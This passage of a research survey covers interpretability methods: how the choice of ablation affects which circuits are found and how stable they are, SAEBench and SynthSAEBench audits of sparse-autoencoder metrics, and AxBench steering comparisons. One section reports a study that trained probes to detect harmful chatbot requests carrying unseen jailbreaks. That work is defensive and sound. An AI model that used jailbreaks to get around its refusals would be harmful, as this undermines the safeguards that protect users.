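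*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks heads in GPT-2 small on the IOI task to find backup heads, which take over when other heads stop working. The researchers recomputed the ranking with zero, mean and resample ablation, and with random values matched to the heads' usual activations. The method scored between 0.941 and 0.974 each time, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that its success doesn't depend on a particular replacement value, at least on this task.

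The outcome was less clear in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which studies how to adapt language models to languages with little training data. When it replaced mean ablation with zero ablation as a check, faithfulness became more variable. In one Llama model, a comparison set of heads labelled "near-zero" was the most faithful set on several languages when all other heads were zeroed. But removing that set did much less harm than removing the proposed circuit, so faithfulness alone would have favoured the wrong set. The paper suggests that other heads may duplicate the set's work, or that zeroing the remaining heads may remove interference.

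A circuit that beats a random baseline still needs to be tested under a second kind of ablation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses resample ablation to test whether a circuit can do the task alone. All 75 circuits beat 100 random sets of edges of the same size. This shows that the choice of edges matters, but not whether the circuits would score as well under another kind of ablation.

A circuit trained under one kind of ablation is at particular risk of depending on it. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) alternates between cutting a model's least important connections and training a small set of added weights so that the remaining connections reproduce the original outputs. The resulting circuits were smaller than those from the strongest standard method in 30 of 32 combinations of task and model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Throughout, the study replaced the activation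 on each cut connection with one from a corrupted prompt.

Senthil Kumar acknowledges that the edge counts depend on this kind of ablation. The added weights may also have adapted to the particular activations that replaced the missing connections, so the circuits might not work under another kind of ablation.

### Chance variation and common conventions

A circuit may also change when the ablation stays the same. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits vary when researchers repeat a search on slightly different data. For every edge in GPT-2 small, they computed the exact effect of patching it on each IOI prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the average effect.

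Exact patching is slow, so most searches estimate these effects from gradients. A common method is edge attribution patching (EAP). A refined version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between the original and corrupted inputs. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the average, so an edge that looks important on one sample of prompts may look unimportant on the next.

Méloux and colleagues then drew 100 new datasets by sampling prompts from the original set, with repeats, and searched for a circuit in each. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of shared edges by the total number of distinct edges in the two. The overlap averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks, which is about what two 18-edge circuits would have if they shared 13 edges. It was higher, about 0.8, when the prompts were newly generated or paraphrased.

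They also varied the search settings while keeping the data fixed. The table shows some of the results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on a task in which the model must continue a range of years with a later year. The error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model disagree, and the last column compares each circuit with the one in the first row.

| Ablation | How the search combines prompts | Edges | Error | Overlap |
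|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Sum | 28 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Resample | Sum | 16 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Resample | Median | 10 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Mean, separate for each token position | Sum | 33 | 0.41 | 0.30 |

The overlap of 0.09 that Méloux and colleagues highlight comes from a comparison that changes two settings at once. Switching only from mean to resample ablation gave an overlap of 0.57, which is about as much change as redrawing the data caused on average. Given the circuits' sizes, that overlap implies that all 16 edges in the resample circuit were among the 28 in the mean circuit, so the two circuits are more compatible than the overlap suggests. Averaging separately for each token position, which is still a form of mean ablation, changed the circuit more and doubled the error.

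On subject-verb agreement, mean and resample ablation gave almost the same circuit, with an overlap of 0.96. The IOI circuits in this experiment differed more. However, they had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69 per cent of prompts, so their low overlap is weak evidence about whether good circuits are stable.

The amount of noise also matters in noise ablation. Méloux and colleagues varied it from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small, and the overlap between circuits was most erratic at around 0.2. They recommend that researchers report how much a circuit changes when the data is redrawn, and test several intervention strengths instead of one.

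Another response is to agree on conventions. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller et al., 2025) provides shared tasks with a fixed way of building each corrupted prompt. For IOI, it swaps the two people's roles so that the other name becomes correct. For multiple-choice questions, it reorders the options. One part of the benchmark ranks methods for locating circuits, and EAP-IG generally ranks highest.

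Shared prompts make it easier to compare methods, but researchers still combine them with different tests. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used MIB's corrupted prompts to find circuits and then evaluated the circuits mainly with zero ablation. Senthil Kumar builds IOI prompts differently, by replacing the second mention of the subject with a third name. MIB's swapped sentence points to the wrong name, whereas the sentence with three names only stops implying the right one. Two papers can therefore both report results on "IOI" while testing whether the circuit withstands different changes. A convention prevents these accidental differences only if everyone adopts all of it, and it still can't show that the chosen ablation suits a particular claim.

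### What agreement between ablations can miss

A circuit can pass tests under several kinds of ablation without being specific to its task. Li and Subramani studied five models on six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions. They built circuits from attention heads and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. They tested whether a circuit mattered by removing it and comparing the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing a random set of components of the same size and composition.

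The choice of ablation made little difference, so the result is robust by the usual standard. The drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. For circuits found with EAP-IG, removing the circuit reduced accuracy more than removing the random set did. The difference averaged 56 per cent of the original accuracy under zero ablation and 59 per cent under mean ablation.

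But removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage. For circuits found with EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing other tasks' circuits under zero ablation, and by 1.6 points more under mean ablation. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks, which the models need for many tasks. Both ablations correctly showed that these blocks mattered, but without the comparison across tasks, a researcher might have described them as the model's circuit for addition.

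Agreement did not mean the circuit was unique either. Li and Subramani searched for circuits with both EAP-IG and relevance patching. The circuits the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, whereas the circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit lowered performance by 29 points more than removing the other tasks' circuits under zero ablation, and by 36 points more under mean ablation. However, the neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up only about 4 per cent of a typical example's circuit, so these circuits reveal little about how the model handles a task in general.

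Different kinds of ablation can also all miss the same component. *Conditional Co-Ablation* compared its method with the usual one of removing one head at a time, which scored only 0.60 to 0.75 at finding backup heads, whichever of four replacement values the researchers used. A backup head does little while the main heads are working, so removing it alone has little effect. Removing the main heads first solves this problem, but repeating the test with another replacement value doesn't.

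Zero, mean and resample ablation are also limited because they don't choose the replacement according to the prompt's correct answer. Ahmad and colleagues show that, if the responses are linear, such an ablation can remove the part of a signal that distinguishes true statements from false ones but cannot reverse it for both kinds of statement. Their intervention moves the activation on each prompt towards the activation on its partner prompt, so it can test whether a later component's contribution changes sign when the signal does. A change of sign is stronger evidence that the two are linked than a change after deleting the signal.

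Finally, tests with different ablations usually use the same prompts. In the replication of work on weight-sparse transformers, some pronoun circuits seemed to follow a different rule from the full model, but the difference appeared only on sentences about two people of the same gender. Repeating the test on the original sentences with zero, mean and resample ablation could have produced the same high score each time.

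## SAEBench and the testing of sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

Since 2023, researchers have proposed many new types of sparse autoencoder (SAE) and have mostly ranked them by how accurately they reconstruct a model's activations at a given sparsity (number of active latents). Training optimizes almost exactly this, so a better score shows that training worked, but not that the latents are useful.

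In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme case in which an SAE with an unlimited dictionary gives every activation its own latent. This SAE would reconstruct each activation perfectly with a single active latent but explain nothing about the model.

Researchers therefore began to compare SAEs with simpler methods on tasks that matter for other reasons, and many of the results were disappointing.

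### Building probes from latents

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs help researchers train better probes. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. An ordinary probe uses all of a model's activations at the last token of a text. Their SAE probes used only the latents, usually 16 or 128, whose average values differed most between the two classes. They hoped that a probe limited to a few meaningful latents would be less likely to learn accidental patterns from poor training data.

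They compared the SAE probes with five standard methods: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. To keep the comparison fair, they imagined two researchers, one who can choose among the five standard methods and one who can also choose an SAE probe. For each dataset, each researcher picks the method that does best on validation data, and only that method is then scored on the test data. This prevents an SAE probe from winning merely because someone tried many versions and reported the one that happened to score best on the test data.

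With plenty of balanced data from Google's Gemma-2-9B, the second researcher chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets and did slightly worse on average. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the task harder in four ways:

- Data scarcity: they cut the training set to as few as two examples.
- Class imbalance: they reduced one class to as little as 5 per cent of the examples.
- Label noise: they flipped up to half of the training labels.
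- Covariate shift: they changed the form of the test examples, for instance by translating them. This covered eight datasets.

Adding SAE probes made no meaningful difference when data was scarce or classes were imbalanced. In the other two conditions, the validation data did not resemble the test data, so one SAE probe was compared directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did worse on average.

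One latent shows how an SAE probe can fail under covariate shift. It seemed to detect mentions of living rooms. Its AUROC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.99 on English sentences but fell to 0.64 on French translations, because the latent did not respond to the French phrase.

SAEs at first looked more useful for finding faults in datasets. A latent that responds to ungrammatical text led Kantamneni and colleagues to many wrong labels in CoLA, a well-known collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They later found that logistic regression exposed the same kind of error. The latent classified the mislabelled sentences more accurately than logistic regression, but the two were about equally accurate on the whole corrected test set, so the latent must have been worse on the sentences whose original labels were right.

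Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. They had combined latents from every token instead of using only the last. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, SAE probes beat the last-token baselines on 19.6 per cent of datasets, up from 2.2 per cent. They then gave the ordinary probes a better way to combine tokens, and the figure fell to 8.7 per cent, so more than half of the apparent wins had depended on a weak baseline.

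Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight types of SAE published between October 2023 and December 2024. Probes built on newer types performed slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Probing is only one use of SAEs, and they acknowledge that even a dictionary of the model's true concepts might improve probes only a little.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team obtained a similar result on a safety task. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. Some requests came with a jailbreak, text designed to get around a model's refusals. The team trained on four jailbreaks and tested on two others. The data also included harmless prompts that contain harmful text, such as a request to count the words in it.

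Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. No single latent could fit the training data. Probes using about 20 latents fitted it and worked on similar prompts, but did clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

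The comparison slightly favoured the linear probes, because the team had used SAE latents to find and remove accidental differences between harmful and harmless prompts, such as brackets at the end, which a linear probe might otherwise have learned. Smith and colleagues also point out that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the SAE could be working as intended. They still gave SAE research a lower priority, but kept SAEs as a tool, particularly for exploring unexplained behaviour. They advised other researchers to spend much less effort on improving reconstruction.

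### What SAEBench measures

SAEBench brings eight metrics together in one open-source suite. The first is the traditional measure of reconstruction, which compares the model's errors in predicting text under three conditions:

loss recovered = (H_SAE − H_zero) / (H_original − H_zero)

H_original is the normal model's prediction loss, H_SAE is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations, and H_zero is the loss when zeros replace them. If the three losses are 2, 2.4 and 10, the SAE recovers 95 per cent of the gap between H_zero and H_original. Researchers read this score together with the number of active latents, because having more of them makes reconstruction easier.

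Four other metrics cover interpretability, concept detection and editing:

| Metric | What goes in | What the test computes | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-interpretability | 1,000 randomly chosen latents and passages of text | How accurately a language model predicts, from its own description of a latent, which of 14 passages activate it | The descriptions predict when latents are active |
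| Sparse probing | Labelled texts for 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying a language | The accuracy of a probe that reads only the one, two or five most relevant latents | A few latents are enough to detect a concept |
| RAVEL | Prompts about cities and Nobel laureates | Success at changing one fact by swapping latent values, averaged with success at leaving other facts alone | Different facts have different latents |
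| Unlearning | Text and questions about dangerous biology, with unrelated text and questions for comparison | How far accuracy on the biology questions falls when biology latents take negative values, provided other accuracy stays above 99 per cent | Researchers can remove the knowledge with few side effects |

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind criticize the usual auto-interpretability score because it averages over randomly chosen latents. An SAE may have a few latents that are active on a large share of all text and have no clear meaning. These latents affect many reconstructions but hardly change an average over 1,000 latents. The team therefore tried weighting each latent by how often it is active.

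### Testing whether latents separate concepts

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether researchers can remove a bias from a classifier by switching off a few latents. One version uses short biographies and works as follows:

1. Train a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses. It can learn gender, profession or a mixture of the two.
2. Train a second probe to recognise gender, and use it to find the latents that contribute most to gender.
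3. Set these latents to zero, and test the first classifier on biographies in which gender and profession are unrelated.

If A stands for accuracy at identifying the profession, the score is

SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_fair − A_biased)

A_fair is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. If the biased classifier is right 60 per cent of the time, the edited one 74 per cent and the fair one 95 per cent, the score is (74 − 60)/(95 − 60), or 0.4. A high score means that a small group of latents contains most of the information about gender and little about profession.

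Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends this idea to datasets without a built-in bias. Researchers train one probe for each of several classes, such as accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker. They find the latents most relevant to one class, set them to zero and measure how much accuracy each probe loses:

TPP = average loss for the targeted class − average loss for the other classes

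If removing the dentist latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 20 percentage points and that of the other probes by 2 points on average, the score for dentists is the difference, 0.18. The score would be lower if the latents missed part of the concept or also represented other professions.

Karvonen and colleagues chose to remove latents because this is a stricter test than steering. Increasing a few latents can change a model's behaviour even if many others also represent the concept, whereas setting latents to zero removes a concept only if the set includes all the latents that represent it. For their main results on both metrics, they remove 20 latents, which they consider a practical number for a person to inspect.

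SAE training encourages a fault called feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has one latent for mammals and another for pigs. Every mention of a pig activates both. If the mammal direction is added to the pig latent, the mammal latent can stay inactive on pigs. The reconstruction is just as good with one fewer active latent, so training favors the change. But the mammal latent now detects mammals except pigs, and its label is unlikely to mention the exception.

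SAEBench measures absorption with the first letters of words, because the correct answer is always known. For each letter, the test trains a probe on the model's activations and takes the probe's direction as the letter's true direction. It then finds the main latents for that letter, which are the ones that best predict it. For each word that the probe gets right, the test measures how much the main latents and the other latents contribute along the letter's direction. If the main latents fall short, the absorption score is

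absorption = other latents / (main latents + other latents)

For the word "short", a "starts with S" latent might contribute 1 unit and a latent for the word itself might contribute 3, which gives an absorption of 0.75. SAEBench averages absorption over all the words, counting those without it as zero, and subtracts the average from 1, so a high score means the main latents respond wherever they should.

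### How the rankings changed

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on the same text in the same order. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and the number active at once ranged from about 20 to 1,000. Most of the reported results come from Gemma-2-2B, with a smaller model, Pythia-160M, for comparison.

The rankings disagree most clearly on the Matryoshka SAE. Its training requires the first latents in the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on their own, and requires the same of larger and larger groups. This discourages absorption. If the first group contains a latent for mammals but none for pigs, the mammal latent has to respond to pigs or the reconstruction gets worse.

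With fewer than 100 active latents, Matryoshka SAEs came fifth of the seven types on reconstruction, so a researcher who looked only at reconstruction would have rejected them. But in the usual range of sparsity, they did best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP.

Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and auto-interpretability for every type of sparse autoencoder, but made absorption worse and lowered SCR for most types other than Matryoshka. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries split concepts into narrower latents, so that no small group of them covers a whole concept.

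Reconstruction has some value as a guide to performance on practical tasks. The ReLU SAE, the original type, was the worst at reconstruction, and every other type also beat it on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs often disappeared with more than 200 active latents. Their advantage on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and demographic traits poorly.

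The researchers also ran five of the tests on SAEs from a randomized Pythia-1B, to compare with the findings of Heap and colleagues. SAEs from the trained model did much better on sparse probing and SCR but only slightly better on auto-interpretability. On TPP, SAEs from the random model scored higher. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading this as a fault in the metric, because probes on the random model were less accurate to begin with, which makes changes in their accuracy hard to compare.

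### Artificial data with known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) scores SAEs against a known truth by generating artificial activations from chosen features. Each activation is a constant plus a weighted sum of fixed directions, with almost all the weights set to zero. The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that they overlap about as much as a billion features would in the activations of Gemma-2-2B.

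Earlier artificial tests often used a handful of independent features. SynthSAEBench adds several properties that real concepts probably have:

- Some features are far more common than others. The most common one starts with a 40 per cent chance of being active and the rarest with 0.05 per cent.
- About two-thirds of the features belong to family trees. A "golden retriever" feature can be active only if "dog" is, and "dog" and "bird" can't be active together because they are branches of the same parent.
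- Some features tend to occur together.

On average, 34 features are active at a time. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because real models probably also have more features than any SAE has latents. Two scores measure how well the latents match the true features. One, which this section calls feature recovery, is the average similarity in direction between latents and the features they are paired with. The other, the F1 score, measures how reliably a latent is active when its matching feature is.

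Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test because it satisfies the assumption behind SAEs, that activations are sums of fixed directions. They argue that a type of SAE that fails under this favourable condition is unlikely to work on a real language model, where the assumption may be false. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that an SAE will work on a real model.

No type of sparse autoencoder passed completely. The best, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The autoencoders' results were better than in the simpler test by Korznikov and colleagues, where most types recovered less than a tenth of the features, but the two studies measure success differently.

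The benchmark also reproduces the mismatch between reconstruction and SAE quality. Matryoshka SAEs had the best feature recovery despite poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit SAEs, which select their active latents one at a time, reconstructed best but recovered features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso crowded the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed the data even better by exploiting accidental overlaps between feature directions, while their feature recovery fell. With a real model, a researcher would have seen only the improvement in reconstruction.

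The lower-bound argument depends on the artificial data being no harder than real data in other ways. SynthSAEBench acknowledges that nobody knows how many features a real model has, how crowded they are or how strongly they are correlated. If real features are less crowded, an SAE could do badly on the artificial data and better on a language model.

### Testing the metrics themselves

Chanin, who had helped build SAEBench, then used SynthSAEBench to check it. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) covers auto-interpretability, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, as well as sae-probes, a later version of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues. It leaves out absorption, which diagnoses a single fault, and unlearning, which requires a chat model.

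The first test measures noise. Chanin ran each metric five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs that have each been scored once must differ by about

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.9s

before the difference is statistically significant. The √2 is there because both scores are noisy, and 2.78 allows for having only five runs from which to estimate s. With 20 latents removed, as in SAEBench's main results, the average TPP score was 0.045 and s was 0.016. Two SAEs would have to differ by 0.063, which is more than the whole score.

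The second test checks whether a metric can distinguish between SAEs and whether it rises during training. Chanin trained four very different SAEs and recorded their scores at 28 points during training. When the test removed 50 or more latents, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on. Taken literally, this would mean that training makes SAEs worse, which could be partly true because training rewards sparse reconstruction and can encourage absorption. The decline alone therefore does not prove that the metrics are wrong.

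Chanin also trained four nearly identical versions of a Matryoshka SAE, three times each. Researchers usually want to measure small differences like these. Only seven of the 34 scores clearly distinguished differences between the versions from random variation: four measures from SAEBench's core reconstruction tests, two settings of sae-probes, and RAVEL.

For the third test, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and built artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. A good metric should give higher scores to SAEs that recover more of the true features. Auto-interpretability and RAVEL need real language, so this test can't cover them.

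| Metric | Variation between runs (per cent of score) | Correlation with feature recovery | During training |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | 0.2 | No separate test | Rises |
| Sparse probing | 0.3 to 1.2 | 0.49 to 0.87 | Rises |
| RAVEL | 0.2 | No test possible | Rises |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.5 | No test possible | Rises |
| SCR, 10 latents | 4.4 | 0.65 | Falls for two of four SAEs |
| SCR, 500 latents | 6.2 | −0.64 | Falls |
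| TPP, 10 latents | 39 | −0.03 | Rises |
| TPP, 500 latents | 2.8 | 0.60 | Falls |

Chanin concludes that researchers should not use SCR or TPP. The case against TPP is strong. At 10 latents, its scores are very noisy and unrelated to feature recovery. At 500 latents, their correlation with feature recovery is 0.60, but it is even higher (0.71) when the test targets rare features that the SAE has too few latents to represent, so the scores must partly reflect something other than feature recovery.

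The case against SCR is less clear. With 10 latents, its correlation is 0.65, higher than the 0.49 for sparse probing on single features. But this result is unstable. The correlation becomes negative when the test removes 50 or more latents. On three other versions of the artificial data it ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, although each of these figures comes from only five trained SAEs. Chanin also built a perfect SAE directly from the true features, and it scored lower on SCR with 10 latents than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

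The metrics that Chanin recommends can also fail to detect when latents point in the wrong direction. In one control, Chanin shuffled the SAE's decoder so that each latent was active on the same text as before but pointed in another latent's direction. Scores on sparse probing, sae-probes and auto-interpretability hardly changed, because these metrics depend only on when latents are active. SCR and TPP fell to about zero, and RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29. If researchers drop SCR and TPP, RAVEL is the only remaining audited metric that can detect wrong directions, so they need to report either RAVEL or reconstruction alongside the others.

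Sparse probing can also give near-perfect scores to SAEs that differ in quality. On the artificial data, probes using 16 latents were more than 99 per cent accurate on single features for almost every SAE, while feature recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin considers sae-probes the most reliable of the metrics, but it still distinguishes poorly between versions of the same type of SAE.

The audit also weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since SCR and TPP were two of the five metrics on which they won. They still lead on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing, and their results on known features, which don't depend on SAEBench, also favor them. The general finding that reconstruction and quality can diverge therefore still holds, but small differences between SAE types on SCR or TPP are weak evidence that one type is better.

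### How practical the suite is

Smith and colleagues wanted a task that a person could describe without mentioning interpretability. Two of SAEBench's eight metrics clearly meet that standard: unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge, and SCR, which removes a bias from a classifier. RAVEL is a reasonable third, because people sometimes want to change a fact that a model has learned. The other five measure properties of the SAE. Karvonen and colleagues, by contrast, consider most of the tasks relevant to practical problems and name sparse probing and absorption as examples of diagnostic ones.

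Chanin rejects one of the two clearly practical metrics and did not test the other. Only one of the existing test sets for unlearning was usable with Gemma-2-2B, because the model had too little knowledge of the material in the others.

SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with one another, so a high rank also doesn't mean that an SAE is the best tool for the task. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods do better on several of its tasks. On RAVEL, a method trained with the correct answers reached 0.87, while Chanin measured 0.71 for a widely used SAE. AxBench compares SAEs with other methods on steering and concept detection.

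Researchers can report the whole suite or only part of it. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, left out SCR, TPP, absorption and unlearning. Computing time is a minor obstacle to running all eight metrics, which take less than two hours per SAE on a single consumer graphics card, after about two and a half hours of setup. But the software for RAVEL supports only Gemma-2-2B, so researchers studying GPT-2 or Llama have to adapt it or leave it out.

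Their choice fits Chanin's later advice well, but choosing among metrics is risky when the SAEs are similar. The rankings from different metrics had an average correlation of only 0.08 on the four Matryoshka versions, compared with 0.44 on the four very different SAEs. Researchers who propose a small improvement and choose their metrics after seeing the scores can therefore easily find one on which the new version scores better.

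## AxBench and comparison with prompting and other simple methods

SAEBench mainly ranks sparse autoencoders (SAEs) against one another, and until 2025 research on steering had no shared benchmark that included simpler methods such as prompting. In 2024, Anthropic amplified an SAE latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in its chatbot Claude, which then kept bringing up the bridge. The demonstration made SAEs look like a good way to control a model, but it did not include a comparison with telling Claude to talk about the bridge. Other researchers tested steering on examples and tasks of their own choosing, so readers could not tell which method worked best.

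*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs, prompting, finetuning and several simpler methods on the same concepts. Prompting steered best overall, and SAEs were near the bottom.

### How the benchmark works

Wu and colleagues took their concepts from descriptions that a language model had already written for the latents of SAEs for two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in each model.

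For a concept such as baseball, the benchmark produces labelled texts in three steps:

1. A language model decides whether the concept belongs to ordinary text, code or mathematics, and the benchmark draws instructions of that kind from existing datasets.
2. The language model answers some instructions in a way that brings in baseball and answers others normally. Methods that need training learn from these two groups.
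3. For the detection test, it also writes misleading texts, which might use a word like "bat" for the animal.

In the detection test, each method scores every token of a text, and the text's score is its highest token score. The performance measure is AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

In the steering test, the model answers ten everyday instructions while a method pushes it towards the concept. Researchers use five of the answers to choose the strength of the push and score the other five. A judge model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it includes the concept (c), whether it follows the instruction (i) and whether it is fluent (f). The score for the answer is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

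score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is 0 if any rating is 0. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) steered Gemma-2-9B with a latent for China and asked it for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. The model recommended the Forbidden City and the Great Wall. The judge rated this answer 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for following the instruction, so its score was 0. An ordinary average would be 1, the same as for an answer rated 1 on all three. With a latent for alcohol, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added a warning to drink responsibly. The ratings were 2, 2 and 1, which gave a score of 1.5.

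With three ratings of this kind, an answer can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Because the lowest nonzero score is 1, the share of a method's answers that scored above zero can't be higher than its average score. If the average is 0.2, at least 80 per cent of the answers scored zero.

### The methods and their results

The simplest method that uses activations is difference-in-means (DiffMean), the same subtraction of averages that researchers use to steer refusal. It gives a direction w for each concept, and researchers detect the concept by measuring how far an activation h extends along w.

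Wu and colleagues also introduced a method of their own, rank-1 representation finetuning (ReFT-r1), which learns one direction for both jobs. Its detection score for a token is h · w, or zero if that is negative. During training, the method edits every activation in the text:

h_new = h + s w

where s is the average of the k highest detection scores in the text. Training adjusts w so that the edited model becomes more likely to write the answers that contain the concept, and a penalty keeps the remaining detection scores small. The direction therefore has to respond to the concept and also produce it.

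On detection, averaged over the four combinations of model and layer, DiffMean scored 0.942, a linear probe 0.940 and ReFT-r1 0.938. A language model asked whether the concept was present scored 0.929, and the SAE latents scored 0.695. A bag-of-words classifier, which only counts the words in a text and uses no activations, scored 0.914. By Garg's measure, with the ceiling set at 1, DiffMean closes only about a third of the gap between the bag-of-words score and the ceiling.

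The steering scores, on a scale from 0 to 2, are much further apart:

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full finetuning | 0.637 | 0.714 | not run | not run |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| DiffMean | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
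| SAE | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

For prompting, a language model writes an instruction to work the concept into every answer, and researchers put that instruction before the user's request. Prompting isn't applied at a particular layer, so its scores differ between layers only because the concepts differ. LoRA finetunes a model by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. LoReFT learns an edit to a small part of the activations.

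Prompting is far ahead of every other method on Gemma-2-9B, but level with LoReFT on the smaller model. DiffMean's advantage over SAEs is small at the later layer of each model. The clearest result is that SAEs steer much worse than prompting, finetuning or ReFT-r1. SAEs average 0.165, so at least five in six of their answers scored zero.

### Whether the benchmark used the wrong latents

The SAEs may have been at a disadvantage, because every other method learned the concept from the labelled texts or was given its description, whereas the SAE used whichever latent the description originally came from. If the description was wrong, the SAE steered towards something else. *AxBench* acknowledges that the descriptions may be poor, and includes a second version, SAE-A, which uses the labelled texts to find the latent that best separates those with the concept from those without it.

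SAE-A, which chooses a latent by what activates it, raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the SAEs' failure at detection came from the choice of latent. But choosing a latent this way was evidently not enough for steering, where SAE-A brought no improvement and averaged 0.157.

Earlier evidence had suggested that selection mattered. *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* (Makelov, 2024) found that SAE latents could edit a model about as well as directions learned from labels, after a rule that needed little compute had picked out the better SAEs. This result was for one narrow task, completing sentences about two named people.

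Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, propose that SAE-A fails because some latents mainly respond to the input, others mainly affect what the model writes next, and few do both. One latent in their examples is active on the word "primary", but amplifying it did not make the model write about anything primary. At high strength, the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". Another latent promotes words for hair, although hair is not what activates it. Amplifying it moderately produced a sentence about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess.

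To find the second kind, they first list the 20 tokens that a latent's direction favours most when they project it onto the model's vocabulary. They then amplify the latent while the model reads the neutral phrase "In my experience," and look at whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest. The output score is the increase in

(1 − r/V) p

where r is the token's rank among possible next tokens, V is the size of the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. The first factor is close to 1 for any likely token, so the score is roughly the rise in that token's probability. It takes one run of the model per latent and no labelled data. High scores were most common in the last third of the network.

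Arad and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B on AxBench's concepts using only latents with an output score of at least 0.1, and got steering scores of 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. These are about three times the scores in *AxBench*, and the layer 31 score is higher than ReFT-r1's. But when they reran the benchmark without the filter, they got 0.293 and 0.387, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in the original, so most of the improvement at layer 31 did not come from the filter. They suggest that the unfiltered scores were higher than the original ones because they sampled different instructions or because the judge is unstable. Either could also have raised the rival methods' scores if those had been rerun, but Arad and colleagues copied them from *AxBench*.

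Two later papers examine how to choose latents for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds across several tasks that the latents with the highest statistical scores are not the best choice. Latents that point in a similar direction to a probe for the behaviour steer about as well, which suggests that one concept is often split among several latents. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) ranks latents by how much more often they are active on the task than on neutral text, then discards any that barely change the model's output. Many of the remaining latents were still hard to steer with. In a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7 per cent at layer 20 and 46 per cent at layer 36 did not respond within the range of strengths tested. This complicates the advice to look for latents late in the network.

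### Steering with supervised labels

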